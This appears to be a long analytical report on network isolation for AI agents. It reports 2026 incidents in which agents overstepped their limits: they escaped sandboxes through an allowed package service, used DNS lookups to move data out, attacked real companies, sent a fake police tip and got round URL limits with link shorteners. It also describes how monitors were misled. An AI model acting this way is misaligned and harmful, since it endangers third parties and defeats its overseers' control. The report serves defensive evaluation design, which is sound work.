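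Anthropic then added an optional sandbox to Claude Code that lets commands write only inside the project folder and denies network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run commands within them without asking for permission. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure measures the combined effect of the file and network limits.

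Task-completion scores don't measure the time saved by having fewer approval prompts. Benchmarks usually run with no one to approve anything, and a task that finishes after 20 interruptions counts the same as one that finishes after three. Suppose a task triggers 20 prompts and each takes a person 15 seconds. Cutting the prompts by 84% saves just over four minutes, worth $4.20 if the person's time costs $60 an hour. That is slightly more than the $4 per task that isolation cost in the earlier worked example.

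The 84% drop in permission prompts was measured without a control group. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison, and its staff may use Claude Code differently from its customers. It published the figure in the post launching the feature, so it had a commercial reason to choose a flattering measure. The post gives no figures for completed tasks or prevented harm. Turning off every permission check would also eliminate prompts, so fewer prompts are an improvement only if the sandbox limits harm at least as well as the prompts did.

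Anthropic also offers an "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks each action. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

### When the user passes on the attack

Anthropic supports its case for limits outside the model mainly with a February 2026 exercise, in which an employee pasted in a malicious prompt and Claude obeyed it 24 times out of 25. The company argues that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment can stop such an attack, by blocking the upload or keeping the credentials out of reach.

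The default sandbox settings may do neither. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including the usual folder for cloud credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, whom the attacker has already deceived in this case. An administrator can turn on a setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking the user. Anthropic does not report rerunning the malicious prompt under any of these settings, so its conclusion is based on how the controls work, not on a test.

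Ordinary prompt injection succeeds far less often. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. In the earlier worked example, 6% of attacks caused outbound harm, and isolation saved $6 per task and cost $4. If only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, with the same attack rate and breach cost, isolation would save 10 cents per task.

Suppose that 1 attack in 20 comes through a deceived user and succeeds 96% of the time, the rate in Anthropic's exercise. The saving rises to about $4.90 per task, nearly all of it from those attacks, and isolation is worth its cost again. These inputs are rough, because the benchmark covers more than data theft and the 96% comes from a single prompt. But the calculation shows why better models reduce the added benefit of isolation without eliminating it. They get better at refusing attacks they can recognise, and the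 remaining benefit depends on how common the attacks they can't recognise are.

That benefit also remains because attackers keep trying. At the 5–6% success rate reported for 100 adaptive attempts, a campaign to steal a secret worth $100,000 would cost the operator $5,000 to $6,000 on average, enough to isolate 1,250 to 1,500 tasks.

### What an approved domain permits

In the Cowork leak, the sandbox worked as designed, but the files still reached an attacker's account through an address that Cowork needs to function. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now argues that each entry grants a capability, because an attacker can use every function the listed domain offers. The entry that let Cowork send questions to Claude also let it upload files to anyone's account. InfoQ (2026) extends the point to package registries, code hosts and internal development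 services, and adds that an agent can work out unintended uses for an approved service.

The proxy that Anthropic added to check the session token on each request also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

This solution is hard to extend to a long allowlist. Anthropic knows which token each virtual machine should use with Anthropic's own service. An operator would need to write a similar rule for every other site on the list where anyone can open an account.

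Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Companies often run security software that detects suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The logs may not help much in a case like the Cowork leak, and a maker may be unable to count the breaches in its own product, because an upload through an approved service appears as a successful, authorised request.

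### Default settings

Companies that rent sandboxes to developers often leave the network open, as E2B and Vercel do by allowing unrestricted outbound access unless the developer limits it. Products with a built-in agent vary more. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* and AWS's *Resource management*.

| Product | Network access by default | Main exceptions |
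|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | None for commands | The user can approve a command that needs the network; web search uses a stored index |
| Codex in the cloud | None for commands after set-up | Set-up scripts have full access |
| ChatGPT | Live web browsing | The optional Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored pages |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | No sandbox limits, because the sandbox is off | With the sandbox on, Claude Code asks about each new domain |
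| Claude Code on the web | A long domain allowlist | GitHub traffic, connectors and some other hosts bypass the list |
| GitLab Duo, remote tasks | GitLab's own domains and the local machine | No limits if the sandbox can't start |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter, Sandbox mode | AWS's S3 storage service | Domain name lookups could carry data out until April 2026 |

Codex's cloud version uses the preloading strategy from the simple model and installs packages before the agent starts working offline. OpenAI also removes any secrets stored for the set-up scripts before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent can't leak them even if the user has turned the network on. Users who need access can choose a preset list of domains for common software packages, though it includes broad entries such as github.com, google.com and azure.com. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take trial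 and error.

ChatGPT loses several features in Lockdown Mode, which blocks most of its outbound network access. The mode turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and stops code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network. Browsing still works, but only on stored copies of pages, which may be out of date or missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live browsing requests leave the company's network in this mode. Instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still mislead the model.

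OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is meant for people who handle sensitive data and not for everyone, which suggests that it thinks most users would lose too much functionality. It doesn't publish how many tasks fail in this mode or how many leaks the mode prevents. It also warns that leaks remain possible, for example through connected apps. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators must choose which to allow. OpenAI advises against letting the assistant write anything an attacker might be able to see, even through a trusted app. Lockdown Mode has no effect on Codex.

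Claude Code on the web starts with more access than Codex. Anthropic says the product's default list covers package registries, code hosts, and every address under amazonaws.com, googleapis.com and Cloudflare's storage domain. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, a similar list by itself made only one task impossible. But Anthropic's argument about capabilities implies that an attacker could use each of those storage services.

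Some traffic doesn't go through the list, such as connector traffic, which runs through Anthropic's servers. If a user stores a secret for a particular host, the agent can also generally reach that host even when the network setting would otherwise block it. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds the secret to each request, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. But a hijacked agent could still misuse the service that the secret gives access to.

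GitHub traffic goes through its own proxy, which limits some kinds of access to the repositories attached to the session. It also rejects one of GitHub's programming interfaces, so the standard commands for managing issues and pull requests fail and the agent has to use another method. In July 2026, the agent could push code only to the branch it was working on, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The proxy no longer limits which branches the agent can update, and Anthropic directs customers to set such limits on GitHub.

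### When the sandbox cannot start

GitLab Duo is an agent built into GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code. Its remote tasks run in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software and can reach only a few addresses by default. GitLab also offers a longer list of recommended domains but leaves it off by default, warning that an attacker could use those sites to steal data.

These limits apply only if the sandbox starts. If the sandbox software is missing or lacks the permissions it needs, GitLab by default runs the task anyway, logs a warning and applies none of the network rules. The agent can then reach anything the machine running it can reach. Claude Code has a similar default on users' machines. According to Anthropic, if a user has turned the sandbox on but it can't start, commands run without it unless the user or an administrator has set Claude Code to exit instead.

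In the breach formula, r is the share of outbound attacks that can use a permitted path. If a product falls back to running 1 task in 10 unprotected and attacks are spread evenly across tasks, r is at least 0.1, however strict the policy is for the other nine. Neither company reports how often its product falls back to running tasks unprotected.

GitLab now lets administrators block tasks when the sandbox is unavailable. This setting can't guarantee isolation for every project, because GitLab checks only that a command with the right name exists, and a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls what that command does. GitLab therefore suggests a firewall on the machine or cluster where the tasks run, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

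Falling back to an unprotected run lets work continue when the sandbox breaks. GitLab's sandbox broke in June 2026, when a change to GitLab's default configuration stopped new agent tasks from starting in projects that used the default set-up with the sandbox on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the failure to the sandbox's proxy, which didn't support WebSockets, a type of connection that lets two programs exchange messages continuously. Projects with custom agent set-ups kept working.

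The utility formula includes only the loss of tasks that need an outside host, so it leaves out this kind of outage, in which the affected projects couldn't start any agent tasks, even purely local ones. Operators who require the sandbox are likely to have occasional outages like this, and those who allow the fallback are likely to have some unprotected runs.

### A sandbox that still looked up names

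Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. Code in its Sandbox mode is supposed to reach only AWS's storage service. In September 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported that code in this mode could still look up domain names on the public internet. They showed that these lookups could carry commands in and data out, even though ordinary connections failed.

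BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that AWS had advertised the mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access." AWS confirmed the problem, released a fix in November 2025 and then withdrew it, deciding in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the DNS route on April 15, seven and a half months after the first report.

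AWS left name lookups on because programs used them to find the storage service. In March, AWS still regarded this as intended behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. AWS now describes Sandbox mode as having limited external access. Its compliance rule for private networking, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter set to Sandbox or Public mode.

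How much data an attacker could have taken through the network flaw depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account. An attacker could have taken much less from a customer who had granted access to only one bucket.

BeyondTrust describes a demonstration, not an attack on a real customer, and it sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The case is still good evidence that a product's label isn't enough to establish that r = 0. A customer who trusted the original description would have treated the interpreter as fully isolated.

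The Cowork leak also became known through an outside report. Makers choose which of their findings to publish, and outsiders examine some products more closely than others. Anthropic publishes embarrassing cases, which makes its products look worse than those of a company that publishes nothing. Readers therefore can't use a count of known failures to rank these products or to work out a failure rate for any of them.

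### Rules for each request

Some operators need more access than full isolation allows but find a list of allowed domains too coarse. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the network rules built for training a model to work in teams of agents. Avalon-M1 is a research system, not a commercial service, but its 147 training environments covered a wide range of work. The researchers turned the network off where they could, but some tasks still needed packages or pre-trained models from outside.

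One reason for restricting network access was to stop agents from downloading the answers. In one check of a set of coding tasks, agents had fetched the project's code or the official fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking GitHub alone wouldn't have been enough for Go projects, because the public Go registry also supplies later versions of each project.

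Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. Presets for common package registries come after these rules, and any request that matches no rule or preset is denied. A proxy outside the sandbox decrypts and reads each request, so it can let an agent download other packages from the Go registry while blocking the project the agent is supposed to fix.

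The rules can also change during a run. Set-up runs under one policy, and the system switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old policy, so a program started during set-up can't keep using one. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a commercial version of this approach, in which a developer's code checks each outgoing request and can lock down the network once the packages are installed.

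When Avalon-M1's proxy denies a request, it returns an error with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Stating the reason might reduce wasted effort, since the agents in Davidovich and colleagues' tests received only a plain "forbidden" error and often tried the same destination again. Nobody has compared the two kinds of error directly.

The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would deny but lets them through. Before enforcing a new policy, an operator could run ordinary work in this mode to see which legitimate requests the policy would block. The log may overstate the effect on task completion, since an agent that was refused might find another source. Audit mode provides no protection, so it suits trusted tasks without sensitive data.

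Zarov and colleagues conclude that network access is "a policy, not a switch". Their experience supports this for preventing agents from copying answers, because the forbidden material sits on the same hosts as permitted packages. They don't report how much legitimate work their rules blocked, or test whether the rules would stop an attacker from stealing data.

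## Incident reports from AI evaluations in 2026

Zarov and colleagues restricted the network partly to keep agents from downloading answers. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got around a similar restriction and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a test. Over the next three months, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed incidents of their own. In all of these cases, the agents were working on tasks that their own evaluators or users had set, and no incident began with a planted instruction.

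Most of the tasks were hacking exercises, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model could be before they release it. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators usually turn off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in public products.

The table compares four disclosures: OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

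| Disclosure | Declared network policy | Actual access | How the organisation found out | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Package installation through one internal service | Open internet, through flaws in that service | A security alert, 11 days after agents got out | Flawed allowlist |
| Anthropic, July | No internet | Open internet, through a misconfiguration | A review of old transcripts | False belief in isolation |
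| AISI, August | Open internet | Open internet | A security alert, on the fourth day of the activity | Open by design |
| Anthropic, October | Live web access, with limits on some actions | Live web access | A wider review of evaluations and internal use | Open by design |

Only OpenAI's case tested a working restriction on network access. In Anthropic's July cases, the restriction was intended but not in effect, so the agents had no barrier to bypass. AISI's agents and those in Anthropic's October cases were allowed to use the internet. These three disclosures are evidence about what agents do with an open connection, but they can't show whether isolation would have contained them.

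### The one permitted service

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. Their containers had no direct route to the internet. The agents could install packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers. This setup was in effect an allowlist whose only entry, Artifactory, could itself reach the internet.

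On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent then got out by exploiting Artifactory, a service the controls allowed it to reach. Anthropic's argument that an allowlist entry grants a capability applies here too, and that capability may include things the service's maker never intended.

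Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between July 10 and 13, they used login credentials already exposed online together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training runs had reached the internet through Artifactory in May, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. In early July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6 and blocked the paths the agents had used, but within two days agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

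Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI had not discovered it by watching its own outbound traffic, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident only on July 20, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

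Lost work and harm were also linked in this case, which the simple model leaves out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents had turned Artifactory into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Per task, the unsolved ones came up more than 40 times as often as the others.

A network restriction can create impossible tasks of this kind. One of the May training tasks depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access. After a long search for another solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The utility formula counts such a task only as a failure, but the task can also raise the breach rate if the agent is persistent and capable enough, because the agent spends its time looking for a way out. Davidovich and colleagues'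 agents were similarly persistent when they lost a download source, but they mostly looked for substitutes that the policy allowed.

### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's July cases took place in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were in fact online. Anthropic's first report covered three incidents in six runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth:

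- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
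- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion. The review missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four.

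Telling an agent in its prompt that it has no internet access does not block its requests if the machine has a route out. The statement in Claude's prompt may even have made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that the internet was available.

By September, Anthropic had become less confident that a mistaken belief explained the attacks. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company and carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and edited what it saw. When they made the signs of a real network clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not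 have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

An accurate prompt might therefore have helped but not been enough. As in Rahman and Kim's experiments, Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on the wording, and it went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Monitoring can fail in a similar way. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions during a run, caught this behaviour reliably. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is very likely right, since each attack needed an outbound connection. However, OpenAI's case shows that an agent in a restricted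 environment may look for a way out.

### Live access on purpose

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and so the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing, and thought that attacks on real targets were unsurprising with the classifiers also off.

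In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI coding tools. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

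The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. This is weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, because the agents already had internet access and so had little reason to attack it. OpenAI's agents, which had no direct internet access, broke out of their sandbox.

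Anthropic's October disclosure covers more ordinary work, including web tasks and Claude's use by Anthropic staff. The company groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. It considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

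In several of the cases, limits existed only as instructions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another run, on July 18, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on September 28.

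These agents faced no working restriction, with the partial exception of a limit on the length of web addresses. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools impose this limit, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used free link shorteners to get around it. The limit restricted only the form of a request, and the agents could still reach the internet.

Anthropic responded by extending an earlier cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cutoff will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When Anthropic tested its automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped every one. But the company already knew about these cases, so the test doesn't show how many new ones the tools would stop.

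### What 10 runs in 122 can show

About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, but the share varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it would have been 21%. The other five models had a rate of zero, but their 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

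Such calculations assume that the runs are independent, but some of these were not. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

Nor is 8% a breach rate, because AISI counted actions whether or not they succeeded, and the most serious attempts failed.

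The agents were also more likely to misbehave because the classifiers were off and the task was to attack something. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed the task's scope to solve the challenge. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, since AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

In preliminary follow-up experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced the plain prompt used in research with the software and system prompt from its Codex product. It found that this could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. A reduction of that size would bring the 8% in AISI's test below 0.1%, but nobody has tried the change there, and the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

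For an ordinary operator, even a rate that low could matter. In the earlier worked example, isolation cost $4 per task and a breach cost $100,000. Isolation would therefore pay for itself if the agent caused such a breach on its own initiative in more than 1 in 25,000 tasks, regardless of the attack rate. An operator would need about 75,000 independent runs without a breach to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than that. AISI's 122 runs of an offensive exercise can't show this for an agent that fixes bugs.

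Anthropic's July review is much larger, but 6 runs in 141,006 isn't a usable rate either, because the total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are meant to be offline. The share among runs with a live connection could be far higher.

AISI's test also had no comparison group of offline agents, so it can't measure the effect of isolation. Offline agents could not have contacted GitHub or emailed anyone, but some might have attacked the sandbox instead, and others might have failed the exercise because they lacked a tool they needed.

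If the 21% rate for Mythos 5 held and the runs were independent, ten runs under the same conditions would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one unsanctioned action. Anyone planning a similar test should therefore expect such behaviour and plan for it.

### What evaluators lose without live access

An agent tested without internet access may fail because it lacks a tool or documentation that a real attacker could find online. The evaluator may then underestimate how dangerous the model is, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Preloading common tools would only partly solve this problem.

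Some tests, such as EverydayBench, serve no purpose offline. The Tribune reports that Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline after the October cases.

Evaluators also find it harder to learn how an agent treats real people and systems. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. AISI's live test gave more direct evidence of deception, but the people deceived had not agreed to take part.

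Live internet access is meant to improve an evaluation's measurements, but it can also make them unreliable. OpenAI's agents went online to find ExploitGym's solutions, and Dan and colleagues found the same problem in programming benchmarks.

None of the three organisations has published a figure for the loss. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident, it said that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It first blocked outbound access from all workloads in the affected environment and removed Artifactory from it. Under its new design, high-risk workloads can use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Two independent layers of network control surround these workloads.

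AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will require a justification each time it grants internet access. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that it considers their drawbacks acceptable for most tests. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, which should give them less reason to look for another.

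## How to build an evaluation that measures the trade-off

None of the organisations in those incidents had a group of offline agents for comparison, and most of the experiments described earlier changed more than the network. Zhu and colleagues came closest to measuring the network's effect separately, but they used only two tasks. To measure the trade-off between security and task completion, an evaluation needs to run the same agent on many tasks, with and without attacks, under policies that differ only in what can leave the sandbox.

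### Four arms

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation on three axes: the tools the model can use, the protection of the host machine, and the network. In this design, the evaluator keeps the tools and host protection constant and varies only the network policy. This gives four arms, each a group of runs under one policy.

| Arm | What can leave the sandbox | What a comparison with the row above measures |
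|---|---|---|
| Open access | Any request to any host | (baseline) |
| Allowlist | Any request to a named host | The effect of limiting destinations |
| Allowlist with content checks | Requests to the same hosts, if their method, path and body pass the rules | The effect of reading each request |
| No route | Nothing | The effect of losing the remaining hosts |

File permissions, the user account, time limits, preloaded packages and the web tools that run outside the sandbox must be identical in every arm. For the web tools, the easiest way to do this is to switch them off in all arms. Content checks work only if programs trust the proxy's certificate, so the evaluator should install it in all four arms. Otherwise, failures caused by a program rejecting the certificate will look like failures caused by the network rules.

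The prompt is harder to hold constant, because a statement about the network that is true in one arm can be false in another. The evaluation can use a sentence that is true in every arm, such as "network access may be limited; if you cannot finish, report what is blocked". Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recommends giving agents an explicit way to stop and report a block, since an agent facing an impossible task may otherwise start probing the boundary.

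Given the incidents of 2026, the open-access arm shouldn't use the real internet in runs that contain attacks. It can use a closed replica with a package mirror, saved documentation, a code host, the approved service and the attacker's server. The replica will lack some sites that an agent would find on the real internet, so the results may understate how much open access helps agents complete tasks.

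A real connection can also overstate how much isolation reduces task completion, because the agent can look up the answers. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, cites a test by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. When Cursor blocked access to each project's version history and most of the network, one model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops reflect both changes together, and much of the difference probably came from copied solutions. The evaluator should keep published solutions out of all four arms.

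### Twins and task groups

Each attack task needs a matching benign task with the same user request and nearly the same files. Singh and Srinivasa used such a pair to test the publication contract, with README files that differed only in which file the agent had to encode. A control has detected the leak only if it blocks the attack task and allows the benign one, since blocking both could mean that it blocks all encoding.

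The tasks should fall into three groups: those that need a live connection, those that could use preloaded material instead, and those that need neither. The evaluator can sort them by running a known solution with no network route. If the solution passes in a bare container, the task needs neither. If it passes only after someone adds packages or documents, the task needs preloaded material. If it still fails, the evaluator should look for another solution before deciding the task needs a live connection, as with the solvability witnesses in Boundary-Bench.

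Attacks need to be grouped by target too, because testing only one kind of target can hide differences between policies. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, COBRA, on 19 attacks from WASP, a published benchmark for web agents. When COBRA checked only the host, it blocked the 5 attacks aimed at other sites and none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was working on. When it also checked the operation, it blocked all 19. With only the 5 cross-site attacks, the two policies would have looked equally safe. A balanced set of attacks therefore includes leaks to an unlisted server, leaks through an approved service, and local damage.

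### Checking the network before and during each run

Anthropic's July cases happened because nobody had confirmed that the machines were offline. Davidovich and colleagues confirm it in Boundary-Bench with three kinds of probe, which run in each sandbox before the agent starts:

- Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation and must fail.
- Adversarial probes try to get around the rules, for example through nested shells, raw IP addresses, unusual ports or child processes.
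- Enablement probes attempt permitted operations and must succeed.

If a required probe gives the wrong result, the system discards the attempt and starts a fresh sandbox, so a broken setup never counts against the agent. The probes also remove their files, which might otherwise tip off the agent. Enablement probes are easy to forget, but without them, an allowlist that blocks everything by mistake would produce a low breach rate and a large, spurious loss of useful work.

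The sandboxes in *Arctic-SWE* try to connect to three addresses that cloud providers use to hand out machine credentials, and the run fails if any of them responds. The paper also warns against relying on proxy settings to contain an agent. The model can see and remove those settings, so the block has to be in the network itself.

A probe shows only that the policy held at the start of the run. To monitor the rest, an evaluator can redirect forbidden traffic to a decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which studies traps for agents that carry out attacks, describes a container that can reach only one outside service, the model's provider. All other traffic goes to a second container, which logs each connection and name lookup the agent attempts and forwards nothing.

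Decoys also need checking. In that project, a missing software module silently removed the decoy pages from one arm, and the researchers had to revalidate that arm before its final runs. Their set-up also rejects any path visible to the attacker that contains a word such as "honeypot" or "decoy".

A fuller decoy network can test what an agent does when the declared network policy differs from the actual one. Raftari proposes, but has not run, an experiment in which the agent is told that it is offline but can reach a network of fake companies. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it. Control runs in which the agent is correctly told that the network is open would show whether it stops because of the contradiction or whenever it finds a connection.

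The score should depend on when the agent stops. In May 2026, according to press reports that Raftari cites, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations through an internet connection its evaluators had not meant to provide. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but it already had access by then.

These contradiction tests should stay separate from the four main arms, because a false statement about the network can change the agent's behaviour.

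### Counting what arrived

The evaluator should measure harm as Singh and Srinivasa did, using changes to protected files and requests that reach collectors (servers that store whatever they receive), not block logs. If any request reaches a collector in the arm with no route, the isolation has failed, whatever the request contained.

Even collectors can miss a leak if the program that searches them is too simple, as Singh and Srinivasa found in a separate 72-run study of hard cases. The study ran three attack tasks and their benign twins twice under each of six configurations. In one pair the agent encoded a file and sent it, in another it wrote to a file through an alias, and in the third it had to finish a report after a control refused a write. Five configurations match those in the main experiments. The sixth, B5, adds a rule to B3 that refuses all web requests and shell commands once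 the agent has tried to read the secrets file.

| Configuration | Harm found by the original detector | Harm after further decoding | Benign runs passed, loose check | Benign runs passed, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no controls | 5/6 | 6/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| B1: guard | 2/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| B2: sandbox without a network | 0/6 | 0/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| B3: guard, sandbox and mediation | 2/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
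| B4: as B3, with line matching | 2/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| B5: as B3, with the read rule | 0/6 | 0/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |

The original detector searched for the canary in plain text and in base64, a common encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters. The encoded canary can therefore look different depending on where it starts in the text. The detector checked only for the encodings of the canary alone and of the whole original file, but some agents had encoded a slightly different text. Decoding the stored requests revealed three more leaks, one under B0 and two under B1.

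These errors favoured the guard. By the original count, it had stopped both encoded leaks and cut harm from five runs to two. In fact, both leaks got through, and the guard had cut harm only from six runs to four. Singh and Srinivasa could correct the count because they had kept the requests, and they reported the new count beside the old one. Any detector will miss some disguises, so an evaluator should test it beforehand on encoded, split and reworded canaries.

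Every configuration passed 2 of 6 benign runs under the strict utility check, even though some controls blocked legitimate work. Two of the three benign tasks failed in every configuration because the agent typed `\n` where the check required a real line break. B2 refused both legitimate web requests. B5 refused five web requests and five shell commands. At least four of those commands only encoded a public file, and both of B5's runs of that task ran out of turns.

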